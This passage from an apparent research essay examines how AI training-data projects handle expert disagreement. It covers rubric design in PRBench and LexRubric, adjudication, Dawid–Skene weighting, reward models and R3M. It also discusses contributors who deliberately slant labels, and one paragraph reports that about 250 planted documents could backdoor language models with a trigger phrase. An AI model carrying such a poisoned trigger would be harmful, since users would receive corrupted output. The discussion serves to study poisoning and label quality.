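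The developer should also decide which lean to look for before examining the records. About one unbiased contributor in 6,400 would take side A at least 29 times out of 36 by chance. If the developer tested everyone for 100 unrelated leans, about one unbiased contributor in 64 would appear to have at least one of them. Checking only overall strictness could miss a real lean, because a lean on one topic can disappear in the average.

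Even a perfect test would find a lean and not a motive. Suppose a developer has 100,000 contributors. Brandt and 99 others mean to slant the model, while 5,000 sincere members of Moreno's school take side A just as often. The rest are unbiased. If the developer flags everyone with at least 29 answers for side A:

| Group | Contributors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean to slant the model | 100 | about 57 |
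| Sincere members of the school | 5,000 | about 2,830 |
| Unbiased | 94,900 | about 15 |

Only about 2% of the people flagged would have meant to slant anything. A developer who dismissed everyone flagged would remove more than half of a legitimate school of thought and still keep 43 of the 100 people they were trying to find.

Moreno should prefer the long reply whichever company's chatbot wrote it, while Ito may prefer it more strongly when she recognises her client's product. A developer could test for this by showing contributors comparable pairs of replies, some with the companies' names and some without, and checking whether the names change their preferences. The Palo Alto article on PCL-R training recommends a similar check for forensic psychologists, who can compare their average scores for the prosecution with those for the defence. If the names changed a contributor's answers,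 that would be evidence that the interest affects their judgement, whether or not the contributor knows it. Distinguishing Ito from Brandt would take different evidence, such as a message in which Brandt says what he is doing.

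## What data pipelines record about disagreement and what they discard

To detect a lean, a developer needs each contributor's separate answers to many contested questions. Data pipelines often don't keep them. Several experts may work on the same item, but in the best-documented legal projects their work ends up as a single list of criteria, with no record of where they disagreed.

This can happen with a question from a Chinese legal test for AI models, printed in *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user describes a friend, Zeng, who had feelings for them and kept sending them money between December 2024 and April 2025. The two never agreed on interest or a repayment date. Zeng has now sued, claiming the money was a loan, and the user asks how likely he is to win and how to defend the case. According to the reference answer, Zeng is very unlikely to win everything he claims, though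 the court may order the user to return part of the money.

Two lawyers, Shen and Gao, could know the same facts and law and still disagree about Zeng's chances. Shen might agree with the reference answer, while Gao puts the chances at about even because, in her experience, judges doubt that anyone would intend so many transfers as gifts. The ruling in Zeng's case wouldn't show which lawyer had made the better forecast, since even a claim with a 20% chance of success sometimes wins.

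### Recruitment and assignment

Before anyone answers the question, the company running the project knows only the experts' credentials. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) hired 182 professionals to write 1,100 questions on law and finance for *PRBench*. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. Chen and colleagues used legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed China's national legal exam. Shen and Gao could both meet such requirements, but their credentials would not show how differently they read this case.

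The answer then depends largely on who is assigned the question. The data will describe Zeng's chances as low if the question goes to Shen and as even if it goes to Gao. Either way, the project has taken a side without anyone knowing it or making a mistake.

Contributors to commercial projects may not know whom they are working for. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, which The Verge and New York Magazine ran in March 2026. Managers called the AI developer only "the client", and projects had code names. A contributor who worked out the client's identity could not tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts the English original, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries a longer Chinese translation.

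This secrecy has the advantage of working like the blinding Robertson proposed for expert witnesses. But a lawyer who doesn't know who the client is can't disclose that she has sued it, or that she advises its main competitor. And if managers don't explain what the model is for, she has to guess whether she is writing for a worried defendant or another lawyer.

Companies may also divide the work so finely that few people see a whole item. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida whose team writes requests based on fictional cases for an AI model. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds more information. If a reviewer thinks an answer is wrong because the request was ambiguous, the person who could clear up the ambiguity is on another team.

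### Writing: one author shows no disagreement

Suppose the company assigns the question to Shen and asks for a demonstration. She writes a clear answer that says Zeng's chances are low. The record now contains one opinion, and it would look the same whether every lawyer in China shared it or only half did.

Adding readers helps more slowly than one might expect. If a share q of the profession favours one of two answers, the chance that n independent experts all give the same answer is:

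qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

| Independent experts | Profession split 50–50 | Split 80–20 | Split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 68% | 82% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 59% |

Two experts graded most cases in HealthBench. When a profession is evenly divided on a question, two experts will still agree about half the time, and the data will then show no disagreement. The data will also show none whenever a single author writes the answer, because it records only one opinion.

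Shen could mention the other view in her answer, and a careful lawyer often would. But that takes time, and some projects keep reducing the time they allow. A retail expert told Dzieza that the limit for each of her tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She had to invent requests that an AI model would fail to handle, and under this time pressure she began asking chatbots to help her write them. Another contributor read his instructions with the time-tracking software switched off so that he would appear faster, and worked unpaid to finish tasks that ran too long.

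Mercor, which ran these projects, bans using AI in such work, but Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. If Shen did this, her forecast might have come from a chatbot, and a second expert who used the same chatbot would seem to confirm it.

The tracking software records working time to the second and shows a prompt asking contributors to confirm they are still working if they stop typing for a few minutes. A company can therefore see that Shen paused for four minutes, but not that she was doubting her forecast.

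### How a rubric spreads its author's opinion

Other lawyers' answers to similar questions may outweigh a single demonstration, but a rubric affects every answer graded with it. Chen and colleagues print five criteria for the question about Zeng. Suppose both lawyers write equally thorough answers, but Gao thinks the case could go either way and advises the user to admit the loan in return for lower interest or payment in instalments.

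| Criterion | Points | Shen's answer | Gao's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that Zeng's chance of winning is fairly low | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cites the rule on private lending and explains that transfer records alone don't prove a loan | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Names at least three factors in the user's favour | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Treats the money as a loan without questioning this or giving counterarguments | −8 | 0 | 0 |
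| Advises admitting the loan in return for easier terms | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **7** |

Gao loses 12 points for one forecast and the advice based on it. The criterion worth −8 is much fairer to her. It penalises an answer for ignoring the other side, whichever side the author takes, so a lawyer who thinks Zeng might win can still satisfy it.

PRBench's finance questions contain similar judgments. One is how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum in a crisis. The ratio compares assets that are easy to sell with the cash the bank expects to lose over the next 30 days. An answer earns seven points for using loans repaid the same day first, and overnight or one-week loans only if the bank still needs money. A treasurer might reasonably want to borrow for longer than 30 days at the outset, because the repayment would fall outside the period the ratio covers,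 but the rubric gives no credit for this.

Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models and repeated each evaluation three times, which gave 60 verdicts per criterion. If training uses Shen's rubric, a model will always score lower for calling the case even than for calling it a likely win for the user in an otherwise identical attempt.

### Review: what a second expert leaves behind

For each PRBench question, a second expert reviewed and edited the author's work and sent feedback. A program then checked whether the criteria followed the project's rules. For example, each criterion had to test only one thing, and most readers had to be able to agree on whether an answer met it. Staff also inspected a random subset by hand.

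Suppose Gao is the second expert. If she changes "fairly low" to "about even", her edit replaces Shen's opinion, and the finished rubric again contains one view. If she applies the courts' test and accepts Shen's forecast because competent lawyers could defend it, she is reviewing well, but she changes nothing, so the item looks as if the two lawyers agreed.

At the end of the project, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and wrote a short justification. Agreement required the criterion to be well constructed, accurate and relevant. The experts accepted 93.9% of criteria, which sounds close to unanimous. But PRBench has an average of 17.6 criteria per question. If the objections were spread at random, the chance that a rubric drew none would be:

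0.939^17.6 ≈ 0.33

About two-thirds of the questions would then have at least one disputed criterion. The true share is probably lower, because disputed criteria tend to cluster in badly written rubrics.

The 93.9% also leaves out two kinds of disagreement. An expert who would have given a criterion two points instead of ten could still accept it, and one who thought the rubric lacked something important had nowhere to record that. If the check covered the whole published set, experts rejected about 1,180 criteria. Akyürek and colleagues don't report whether they removed, reworded or kept them. The written justifications would show which rejected criteria were mistakes and which were contested views, so they may be the project's most useful record of disagreement.

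Reviewers in commercial projects may work under much worse conditions. A communications expert who left one such project told the news site Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. Guidelines and rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Some team leaders posted "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues worried that one poor rating could end their work.

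In such a project, Gao would have little reason to write that a question has two defensible answers. These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to journalists, most under pseudonyms, so we can't tell from them how common such conditions are. Other contributors described well-run projects and good pay.

### LexRubric: three lawyers, one rubric

LexRubric's design captures more disagreement at the start. Under it, Shen and Gao would both have written down their forecasts. Three legal experts worked on each question in separate rounds, and the project collected independently written candidate rubrics. Reviewers then merged these into one.

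A reviewer who found that Shen rewarded "fairly low" and Gao rewarded "about even" could choose one, drop both, or write a broader criterion that accepts either. These choices would give models different scores, but the finished rubric wouldn't show that the reviewer had made one. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the candidates conflicted. All three lawyers may have agreed on the published item about Zeng, or two may have outvoted the third.

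In the next check, large, medium and small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 answered every question. The team flagged a question if a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one, or if all three scored about the same. An AI system then proposed repairs to vague or overly broad criteria, and legal experts reviewed the changes. The team discarded questions that still failed to separate strong answers from weak ones, leaving 649 of 872 questions.

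This is a sensible way to find broken rubrics, but it can also flag contested questions. If the largest model answers as Gao would and the smallest as Shen would, the smallest may score higher, and the question will look defective. Experts could notice this during the repair and keep the question. If they don't, the finished test will contain fewer questions on which a strong model's answer differs from a competent lawyer's.

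| | PRBench | LexRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | The expert who wrote the question | Several experts, independently |
| Who checked them | A second expert edited them, and another accepted or rejected each one | Reviewers merged the drafts, and experts confirmed AI-assisted repairs |
| Agreement on the criteria | Experts accepted 93.9% | No figure |
| Agreement on whether answers met them | Kappa 0.589 between two experts | Kappa 0.589 between experts and an AI judge |
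| What happened to disputed criteria | No account | Reviewers settled them while merging |
| What the team published | Questions, final criteria, weights and categories | Questions, reference answers, final criteria, points and categories |

The two kappas are equal by coincidence and measure different things. PRBench's kappa measures agreement between two experts who graded answers to 101 tasks. They often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, even though the project had designed the criteria to be objective. LexRubric's kappa measures how closely three experts agreed with the AI judge, but not with each other, when grading six models' answers to 50 questions.

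The LexRubric experts may also have worked quickly. With about 19 criteria per question, each expert had to give roughly 50 × 6 × 19 = 5,700 verdicts. Chen and colleagues put the total cost at about $221, or $74 per expert. At ten seconds a verdict, the work would take almost 16 hours and pay less than $5 an hour. Either the experts spent much less time on each verdict or the published cost is incomplete.

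Both projects also require every criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader needs no outside material. This makes grading cheaper and more consistent, but the source behind a criterion has no further use once the criterion is written. LexRubric partly avoids the problem because many of its criteria name the legal article that an answer should cite. PRBench encouraged authors to hint at the jurisdiction in the question, and the team later used software to infer the country or state each question concerned, which an author could have recorded in a few seconds.

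### Adjudication: the sleep technologists

When independent judgments conflict, a project may hand the dispute to one person, as the French legal study did with its third annotator, or have the experts discuss it. *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, studied the second method with three certified sleep technologists in Toronto.

The technologists worked from eight two-hour recordings of brain activity and other signals, half from healthy people and half from patients with Parkinson's disease. They independently assigned each 30-second piece to one of five stages, such as waking or dream sleep. They disagreed on 29% of the 1,920 pieces. Kappa between pairs of technologists ranged from 0.68 to 0.71.

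The researchers then chose 30 disputed pieces for discussion in person, with no time limit and no vote. The three could agree on a stage or declare the case irresolvable, and they agreed on a stage every time.

This result does not establish that all the disputes could be resolved. Even if the 30 cases had been a random sample, up to about 10% of all the disputes could be irresolvable without any appearing among the 30, just by chance. The three experts also discussed each case until they either agreed or jointly gave up, and they may have been reluctant to give up because it felt like failure.

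Some of the questions may not have had a single right answer either. One of the two most common reasons for disagreement was that a 30-second piece contained more than one stage. The experts had to decide which stage was dominant, so their unanimous label for such a piece is partly a convention. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that the brain can take minutes to pass from one state to another, and that different parts of it can be in different states at once.

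The other common reason, trivial by comparison, was that the technologists had set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same wave looked larger to one than to another. A short conversation revealed the mismatch, which voting would have missed. In three cases, settling a dispute over an earlier piece also settled one over a later piece. These are strong reasons to ask experts why they disagree before deciding who is right.

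### Who wins a discussion

Schaekermann and colleagues compared each technologist's original labels with the group's final decisions on the 30 disputed pieces.

| Original labels | Kappa with the group's decisions |
|---|---|
| Technologist A | 0.63 |
| Technologist B | 0.50 |
| Technologist C | 0.02 |
| Majority of the three | 0.54 |

Technologist C's first opinions matched the outcomes about as often as expected by chance. C may have been wrong more often and recognised it when the others explained their reasoning. C may also have been less senior, less confident or more tired of arguing. The study didn't measure any of this, so it can't show which explanation is right.

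The last row is some evidence that majority pressure alone did not determine the group's decisions. If two colleagues had always overruled the third, the decisions would have matched the majority almost perfectly, but they matched it much less often. Arguments, or an unusually persuasive individual, sometimes moved two people towards the third person's view.

Schaekermann and colleagues review earlier research that found both benefits and risks in discussion. Eye specialists who discussed photographs in person caught substantially more disease than a majority vote did. But in a hiring exercise, some participants said they had changed their opinions to appease others. Jurors who had to be unanimous changed their minds more and were more confident in the verdict, so confidence after a discussion is poor evidence that the group was right. Under time limits, people exchange fewer arguments and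 tend to become polarised, which is a concern for projects that keep shortening their tasks.

A project can reduce these risks by collecting each expert's answer before the discussion and again, privately, afterwards. Experts who change their answers should explain why. If Gao says she had overlooked that the user once refused to borrow from Zeng, the dispute was resolvable, and considering that fact resolved it. If she says only that the others seemed sure, the dispute is still unresolved. If she and Shen both know every fact, accept each other's reasoning as competent and still give different forecasts, the project should record the disagreement as irresolvable on present evidence.

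That label should be open to revision, because a study of how Chinese courts ruled in several hundred similar cases might settle a question that two lawyers couldn't settle from experience.

### Delivery and a minimal record

The Chinese translation in 凤凰网 describes data companies as selling verified human expertise as a reliable standard of truth. A company that sells its data this way has little reason to tell the AI developer at delivery that one of its experts disagreed. The contracts are secret, so some developers may receive individual judgments anyway. Public datasets show that these judgments can be preserved. OpenAI kept separate physicians' verdicts for HealthBench, and the Czech legal team published every annotator's original labels, which let outsiders study the disagreement.

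A record that kept the essential information would be short. For the invented dispute between Shen and Gao, it might look like this:

| What to keep | Entry |
|---|---|
| Each expert's answer before discussion | Shen: Zeng will probably lose. Gao: about even |
| Reasons | Shen: transfers alone don't prove a loan. Gao: judges doubt that so many transfers were gifts |
| Sources | The court rule on private lending; Gao also relies on her own cases |
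| Jurisdiction and date | Mainland China, May 2026 |
| Interests | Shen: none. Gao: often represents lenders |
| Adjudicator's decision and grounds | Use Shen's forecast because the user had refused to borrow. Gao's view is defensible and she still holds it |

The separate answers let the developer measure agreement and look for consistent leanings across many questions. The reasons and sources help distinguish a slip from a considered opinion. With the jurisdiction and date, the developer can find every answer that a new ruling or guideline has made out of date. Gao's work for lenders is a reason to look at her other answers on debt. The adjudicator's grounds show whether a decision rested on a fact or a preference, which is unknown for almost a third of the disputes in the French study.

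Such a record wouldn't expose Brandt, the invented psychiatrist who wants to slant a chatbot, but it would preserve his answers for comparison.

### Cost, privacy and the need for one label

Projects have already paid to collect some of this information, so keeping it would cost almost nothing. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on annotation, or $177 per question, much of it to have several experts work separately. Storing the candidate rubrics with the merged one would add little to that cost.

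Collecting new opinions is more expensive. Suppose lawyers are paid $150 an hour. One who spends three and a half hours on a question, an answer and a rubric earns $525, and a second who spends 20 minutes on an independent forecast earns $50. For 1,000 questions, second opinions would add $50,000 to a bill of $525,000. At $400 an hour, the rate PYMNTS reports for civil rights attorneys, each second opinion would cost $133. The supply of experts may be a bigger limit than money. Mercor's chief executive puts demand for experts at three to four times what the company can supply, according to Dagens PS.

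A cheaper plan is to ask authors to mark the questions they consider contested, and to get second opinions on those and on a random sample of the rest. If authors mark 200 of the 1,000 questions and the developer samples a tenth of the other 800, the 280 second opinions cost $14,000. The random sample matters because an author who has never met a colleague with Gao's experience won't know that the question is contested.

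Privacy is a harder problem, because a record of experts' opinions, reasons and business interests could damage them if it leaked. Bianet reports that several groups of plaintiffs sued Mercor in April 2026 after a breach at another company exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. A developer can replace names with permanent codes and store business interests separately, but codes protect specialists poorly. PRBench's 182 experts covered 114 countries and territories, so anyone who knew the field might identify who wrote a question about a small country's tax law.

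The record could also harm contributors inside the project. If managers count dissenting answers against Gao, she will learn to agree, and the record will show agreement where she actually disagreed. Managers should therefore rate her on her reasons, not on how often she was outvoted.

The record still supplies the single label that training needs, because the adjudicator has to choose one. It also indicates how far developers can rely on that label. With that information, a developer could replace the criterion that Zeng's chance is "fairly low" with one that requires a forecast, the main reasons for it and an acknowledgement that a court might see the transfers differently. LexRubric's standards already call for honesty about legal uncertainty and a definite answer where the law is clear. Someone has to know whether the law is clear on each question, because a rubric that rewarded caution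 everywhere would produce a model that hedges about settled law.

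## How aggregation and training treat the dissenting expert

Many projects have no adjudicator who could ask experts for their reasons. They combine the experts' answers with a formula that uses only the answers. How a dissenting expert is treated then depends on the assumptions behind the formula about why people disagree.

### From counting votes to weighing them

Majority voting gives each question the answer most judges chose. If a question has a ground truth and three judges are each independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But a careless judge's vote counts as much as a careful one's.

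In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to estimate how reliable each judge is when nobody knows the true answers. In the original data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and used a four-point scale to rate each patient's health before an operation.

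The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each patient has one true rating and that each judge has fixed chances of getting it wrong. A computer then alternates between two steps:

1. Take provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimate how often each judge matches them.
2. Recalculate the probable answer to each question, giving more weight to the judges who matched more often.

It repeats these steps until the figures stop changing. The full model estimates a separate chance for every kind of mistake, or 12 numbers per judge on a four-point scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that this often overfits small datasets, and describes a simpler "one-coin" version with a single reliability for each judge.

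Suppose three psychiatrists, A, B and C, judge whether a chatbot's reply about suicide should open with a crisis line. The one-coin model has estimated that A and B are 90% reliable and C is 60% reliable. A and B say yes, and C says no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand:

yes: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324

no: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006

probability of yes = 0.324 / (0.324 + 0.006) = 98%

C's vote hardly matters. It would take six judges like C to outweigh one like A.

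This weighting works well when questions have a correct answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated judges and known answers, and it was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. *STABLEVAL* (2026) ran another simulation, in which up to 40% of the judges were adversarial. Majority voting deteriorated sharply, while Dawid–Skene had the lowest error. But a simulation's programmer sets the correct answers, so these tests can't show what happens when a question has two defensible answers.

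### How a smaller school comes to look unreliable

C may be as careful as A and B. Suppose A and B belong to one school of psychiatry and C to another, and each gives their own school's answer 90% of the time and slips on the other 10%. The two schools disagree on three questions in eight. C then gives the first school's answer on 90% of the undisputed questions and 10% of the disputed ones:

5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6

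With enough questions, the model would estimate exactly 90%, 90% and 60% and fit the data perfectly. The 98% is then the probability that yes is the first school's answer, not the probability that yes is right. In this example, about 83% of the splits in which A and B outvote C come from questions on which the schools really disagree.

Which expert looks unreliable depends on whom the developer hires. If the developer had hired two psychiatrists from C's school and one from A's, A would be rated 60% reliable instead of C. The effect is worse when a project concentrates on contested questions. If the schools disagreed on three-quarters of the questions, C's estimated reliability would fall to 30%, and the model would count her "no" as evidence for "yes".

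*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method's use of peer agreement "a popularity contest for labels". Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, point out that people can look unreliable merely for holding a reasonable view that differs from the estimated truth. This can also affect their work, because developers can use the same estimates to rate annotators, a practice that *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes as conventional.

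Larger panels add another problem because judges from the same school can share a mistake. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) classes Dawid–Skene as a naive Bayes model, which treats judges' mistakes as independent. If five judges rated 90% accurate all agree, the model puts the odds that they are right at 59,049 to 1, even if all five learned the answer from the same teacher.

A developer can instead estimate reliability from questions with known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, did this and gave its in-house experts a head start worth roughly 50 correct answers. On questions with a ground truth, C would score 90% like her colleagues, which would lower the probability of yes from 98% to 90%. This estimates her skill more fairly, but the aggregate would still go against her. A head start for in-house experts would also favour whichever school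 they belong to.

Tian and Zhu tried to judge reliability without assuming a single true answer. Their method groups people who answer alike and rates those who often end up in large groups as reliable. They tested it on 402 online workers, who were asked to count the humans in a picture of 65 human-shaped drawings. Most said 65, but a small group said zero, presumably because a drawing isn't a human. Both answers are reasonable, but the method always rates the 65 group as more reliable because it is larger.

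Some projects drop disputed items. *DialToM* (2026), a test of whether AI models can anticipate how a conversation will develop, filtered its items using Dawid–Skene and kept only 54.3% of those in the task with lower agreement. Specialists then scored almost perfectly on the items that remained, partly because the filter had removed the ones people disagreed on.

### One truth or several

Chew and colleagues offer a framework for checking whether it is reasonable to assume a single truth. It treats each label as a measurement and has two versions. In the first, an item has one true label, and errors come from the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies and passing circumstances such as tiredness. In the second, each annotator has a personal truth, which combines a shared interpretation with the annotator's stable departure from it.

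The first version fits better if everyone struggles with the same items, and the second fits better if particular people consistently accept or reject one another's answers.

Chew and colleagues applied this to VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators explained their labels and later judged all the explanations. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more across items than across annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale. When they defined it as an annotator rejecting their own earlier explanation, the standard deviations were 0.05 across items and 1.19 across annotators. By that estimate, a typical annotator would withdraw about 7% of their labels, compared with 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical and 2% for one a standard deviation less self-critical.

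A third analysis looked at who accepted whose explanations:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 | 49% |
| Which item it was | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pairing of author and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their test supports this less than they suggest. The test requires the variances for authors and pairings to be much larger than the variance for items, whereas together they are only about a quarter as large. The biggest source of variance is strictness, and a strict judge may read a sentence the same way as everyone else but demand a better explanation. The pairings also include annotators judging their own work, so part of the pairing effect may come from people preferring their own reasons.

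The approach is still useful, because two schools would be clearly visible in the pairings, with members accepting reasons from their own school and rejecting those from the other. To detect this pattern, a developer needs several members of each school and a second round in which they judge one another's reasons. Even then, as Chew and colleagues warn, people may agree consistently because they share a bad habit or the same training.

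### How training turns a split into a rule

Dissent can also disappear during training. A standard reward model gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first reply:

chance of preferring reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Suppose 60% of psychiatrists prefer the short reply to the message about suicide, and 40% prefer the long one. Taking a majority vote before training removes the 40% from the data. If the developer instead keeps every vote, the best-fitting difference in score between the two replies is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, which matches the split.

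The next stage trains the chatbot to earn high scores. A setting called β controls how closely it must stay to its earlier behaviour. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the short reply by e^(difference / β). At 0.1, a common setting, that is e^4.05, or about 58. A chatbot that gave each reply half the time before training would give the short one 98% of the time afterwards. It would match the profession's 60% only if β were 1. The dissenting 40% would have almost no influence on what users receive, even though their votes were kept in the data.

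In practice, reward models have recorded disagreement between raters poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of AI replies. In about 39% of the pairs, people disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The figure was 24% in a second dataset, HelpSteer2.

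The study's reward models scored replies almost as far apart when people disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. These models were small by today's standards. One of them, trained on combined five-point ratings from HelpSteer2, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on the better one and 1.34 points apart when people strongly preferred opposite replies. The average gap was 0.86 points when most people called the pair a tie.

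Many of these disagreements concerned length, format or a vague request, so they aren't a good guide to how often professionals disagree. In a sample from MultiPref, errors in the replies contributed to only 14% of disagreements. A developer who treated all dissent as error would have misinterpreted most of these disagreements.

### Treating dissent as corruption

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do treat outlying preferences as corruption. They list personal bias, ambiguity, lack of training and malice among the causes, and their method, R3M, handles them all alike. It adds a correction, δ, to each label:

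chance of the recorded preference = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply + δ))

Training penalises these corrections, so most should be zero. When a label strongly contradicts the scores learned from the other labels, a correction accounts for much of the conflict, so the label has less influence on the reward model. This is a sensible way to handle Park, the invented psychiatrist who clicked the wrong button.

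R3M can distort a real division of opinion because it discounts the minority's votes when they contradict the majority's. With a penalty weight of 0.2, chosen for illustration, and many separate votes on the same pair, its equations turn a 60–40 split into a prediction of 87–13.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true scores, but only if the share of corrupted labels shrinks as the dataset grows. Occasional mistakes might meet that condition if quality control improves, but labels from a school of thought held by 20% of the profession won't, because they will remain about 20% of the total however many the developer collects.

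On ordinary preference data, R3M improved on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a reward model. R3M's dialogue replies beat the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO's. R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as corrupted. Claude 3, a 2024 AI model, agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the others. That shows the flagged labels were unusual, and some were probably mistakes, but an AI model's disagreement doesn't establish that a person was wrong.

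Their experiments with simulated robots give some idea of how much damage bad labels can do. The researchers reversed the preferences on the pairs with the clearest winners. For one running robot, a score of 1 means it did as well as a robot trained on the true rewards:

| Share of labels reversed | Standard training | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

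Standard training coped with a few reversed labels but collapsed when a quarter were wrong, and R3M helped only a little.

Much smaller amounts of bad data can affect language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. No other training text contradicted those documents about the phrase. Honest answers to similar questions would contradict a slanted answer to a contested question, so it would probably take more slanted answers to change a model's behaviour, though neither experiment measured how many.

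### Answers that may not be settled opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many votes don't reflect an opinion the voter holds, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. People often answer questions on which they have no view, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In one dataset, the same person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

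In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart.

The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, so these inconsistencies did not cancel out. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

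This large effect doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Part of it may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. The filter might then favour people who see harm everywhere over people who make distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models. Experts may have more settled views than these annotators, but the pathologists who contradicted their own diagnoses of atypia show that expertise doesn't guarantee consistency.

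For a developer, the most useful part of the argument is about order: repeat some of the questions before combining the answers, not afterwards.

### Three ways to keep a disagreement

The simplest approach is to train on the spread of experts' answers. If 60% of experts choose the short reply, the model is trained to give that reply a probability of 60% instead of treating it as the only right answer. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition on five datasets in which models that allowed for disagreement nearly always matched the spread of human answers best.

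Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach to rewards. Their model predicts the average score for each reply and how much people's scores vary. Given one strongly contested pair of replies and one agreed pair, it identified the contested pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a standard reward model. This is a modest success, since guessing would achieve 50%, but the model still chose the preferred reply as often as the standard model did, about 66% of the time.

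Knowing the spread of expert opinion doesn't settle what a chatbot should do. If it gave the short reply to 60% of people in crisis and the long one to the rest, chance would decide who got which. The spread is better used to flag the question for experts to examine, or to find out which people each reply suits.

A developer can also model each expert separately. Basile and colleagues describe a proposal to train one model on each annotator's labels and average the models' accuracy. Separate models would keep Moreno's school distinct from the majority, so a developer could choose openly between the two. But this requires many answers per person, and PRBench's experts wrote about six questions each, far too few to model any of them. Grouping experts by school would need less data, provided the developer could identify the schools.

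The remaining option is to teach the model to describe the experts' disagreement. This suits a legal forecast, such as Zeng's chances of winning his money back, much better than it suits a suicidal person, who needs help rather than a survey of psychiatric opinion. The answer must also convey how many experts hold each view, or it will mislead people as the evenly matched Picasso experts would mislead a jury.

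Graders have to reward such answers, but AI graders do so unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues tested one, it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs of replies on which people disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. On vague requests, it scored replies that covered several interpretations at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and replies that asked for clarification at 6.94. A developer who thinks asking for clarification is better would have to say so in the rubric.

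### Suppress or preserve

Moreno sincerely prefers the long reply, while Brandt chooses it to promote a client's style of chatbot. If they give the same answers, any rule that uses only the answers must treat them the same. Hall, who promotes short replies for his own client, has an advantage under several of these rules because he slants his answers towards the majority's.

| Rule | Moreno: honest minority | Brandt: slants towards the minority | Hall: slants towards the majority |
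|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Outvoted | Outvoted | Counts fully |
| Dawid–Skene | Low weight | Low weight | High weight |
| R3M | Discounted | Discounted | Counts fully |
| Removing inconsistent experts | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Training on the spread of answers | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Modelling each expert | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The rules that suppress Brandt also suppress Moreno, and those that preserve Moreno preserve Brandt. None of them stops Hall.

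Which mistake does more harm depends on how many contributors hold the view sincerely and how many are trying to slant the model. In the earlier example of 100,000 contributors, 5,000 sincerely belonged to Moreno's school and 100 meant to slant the model. Suppressing the view they shared would remove the sincere opinion of 5% of the profession, while preserving it would let the 100 raise its share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

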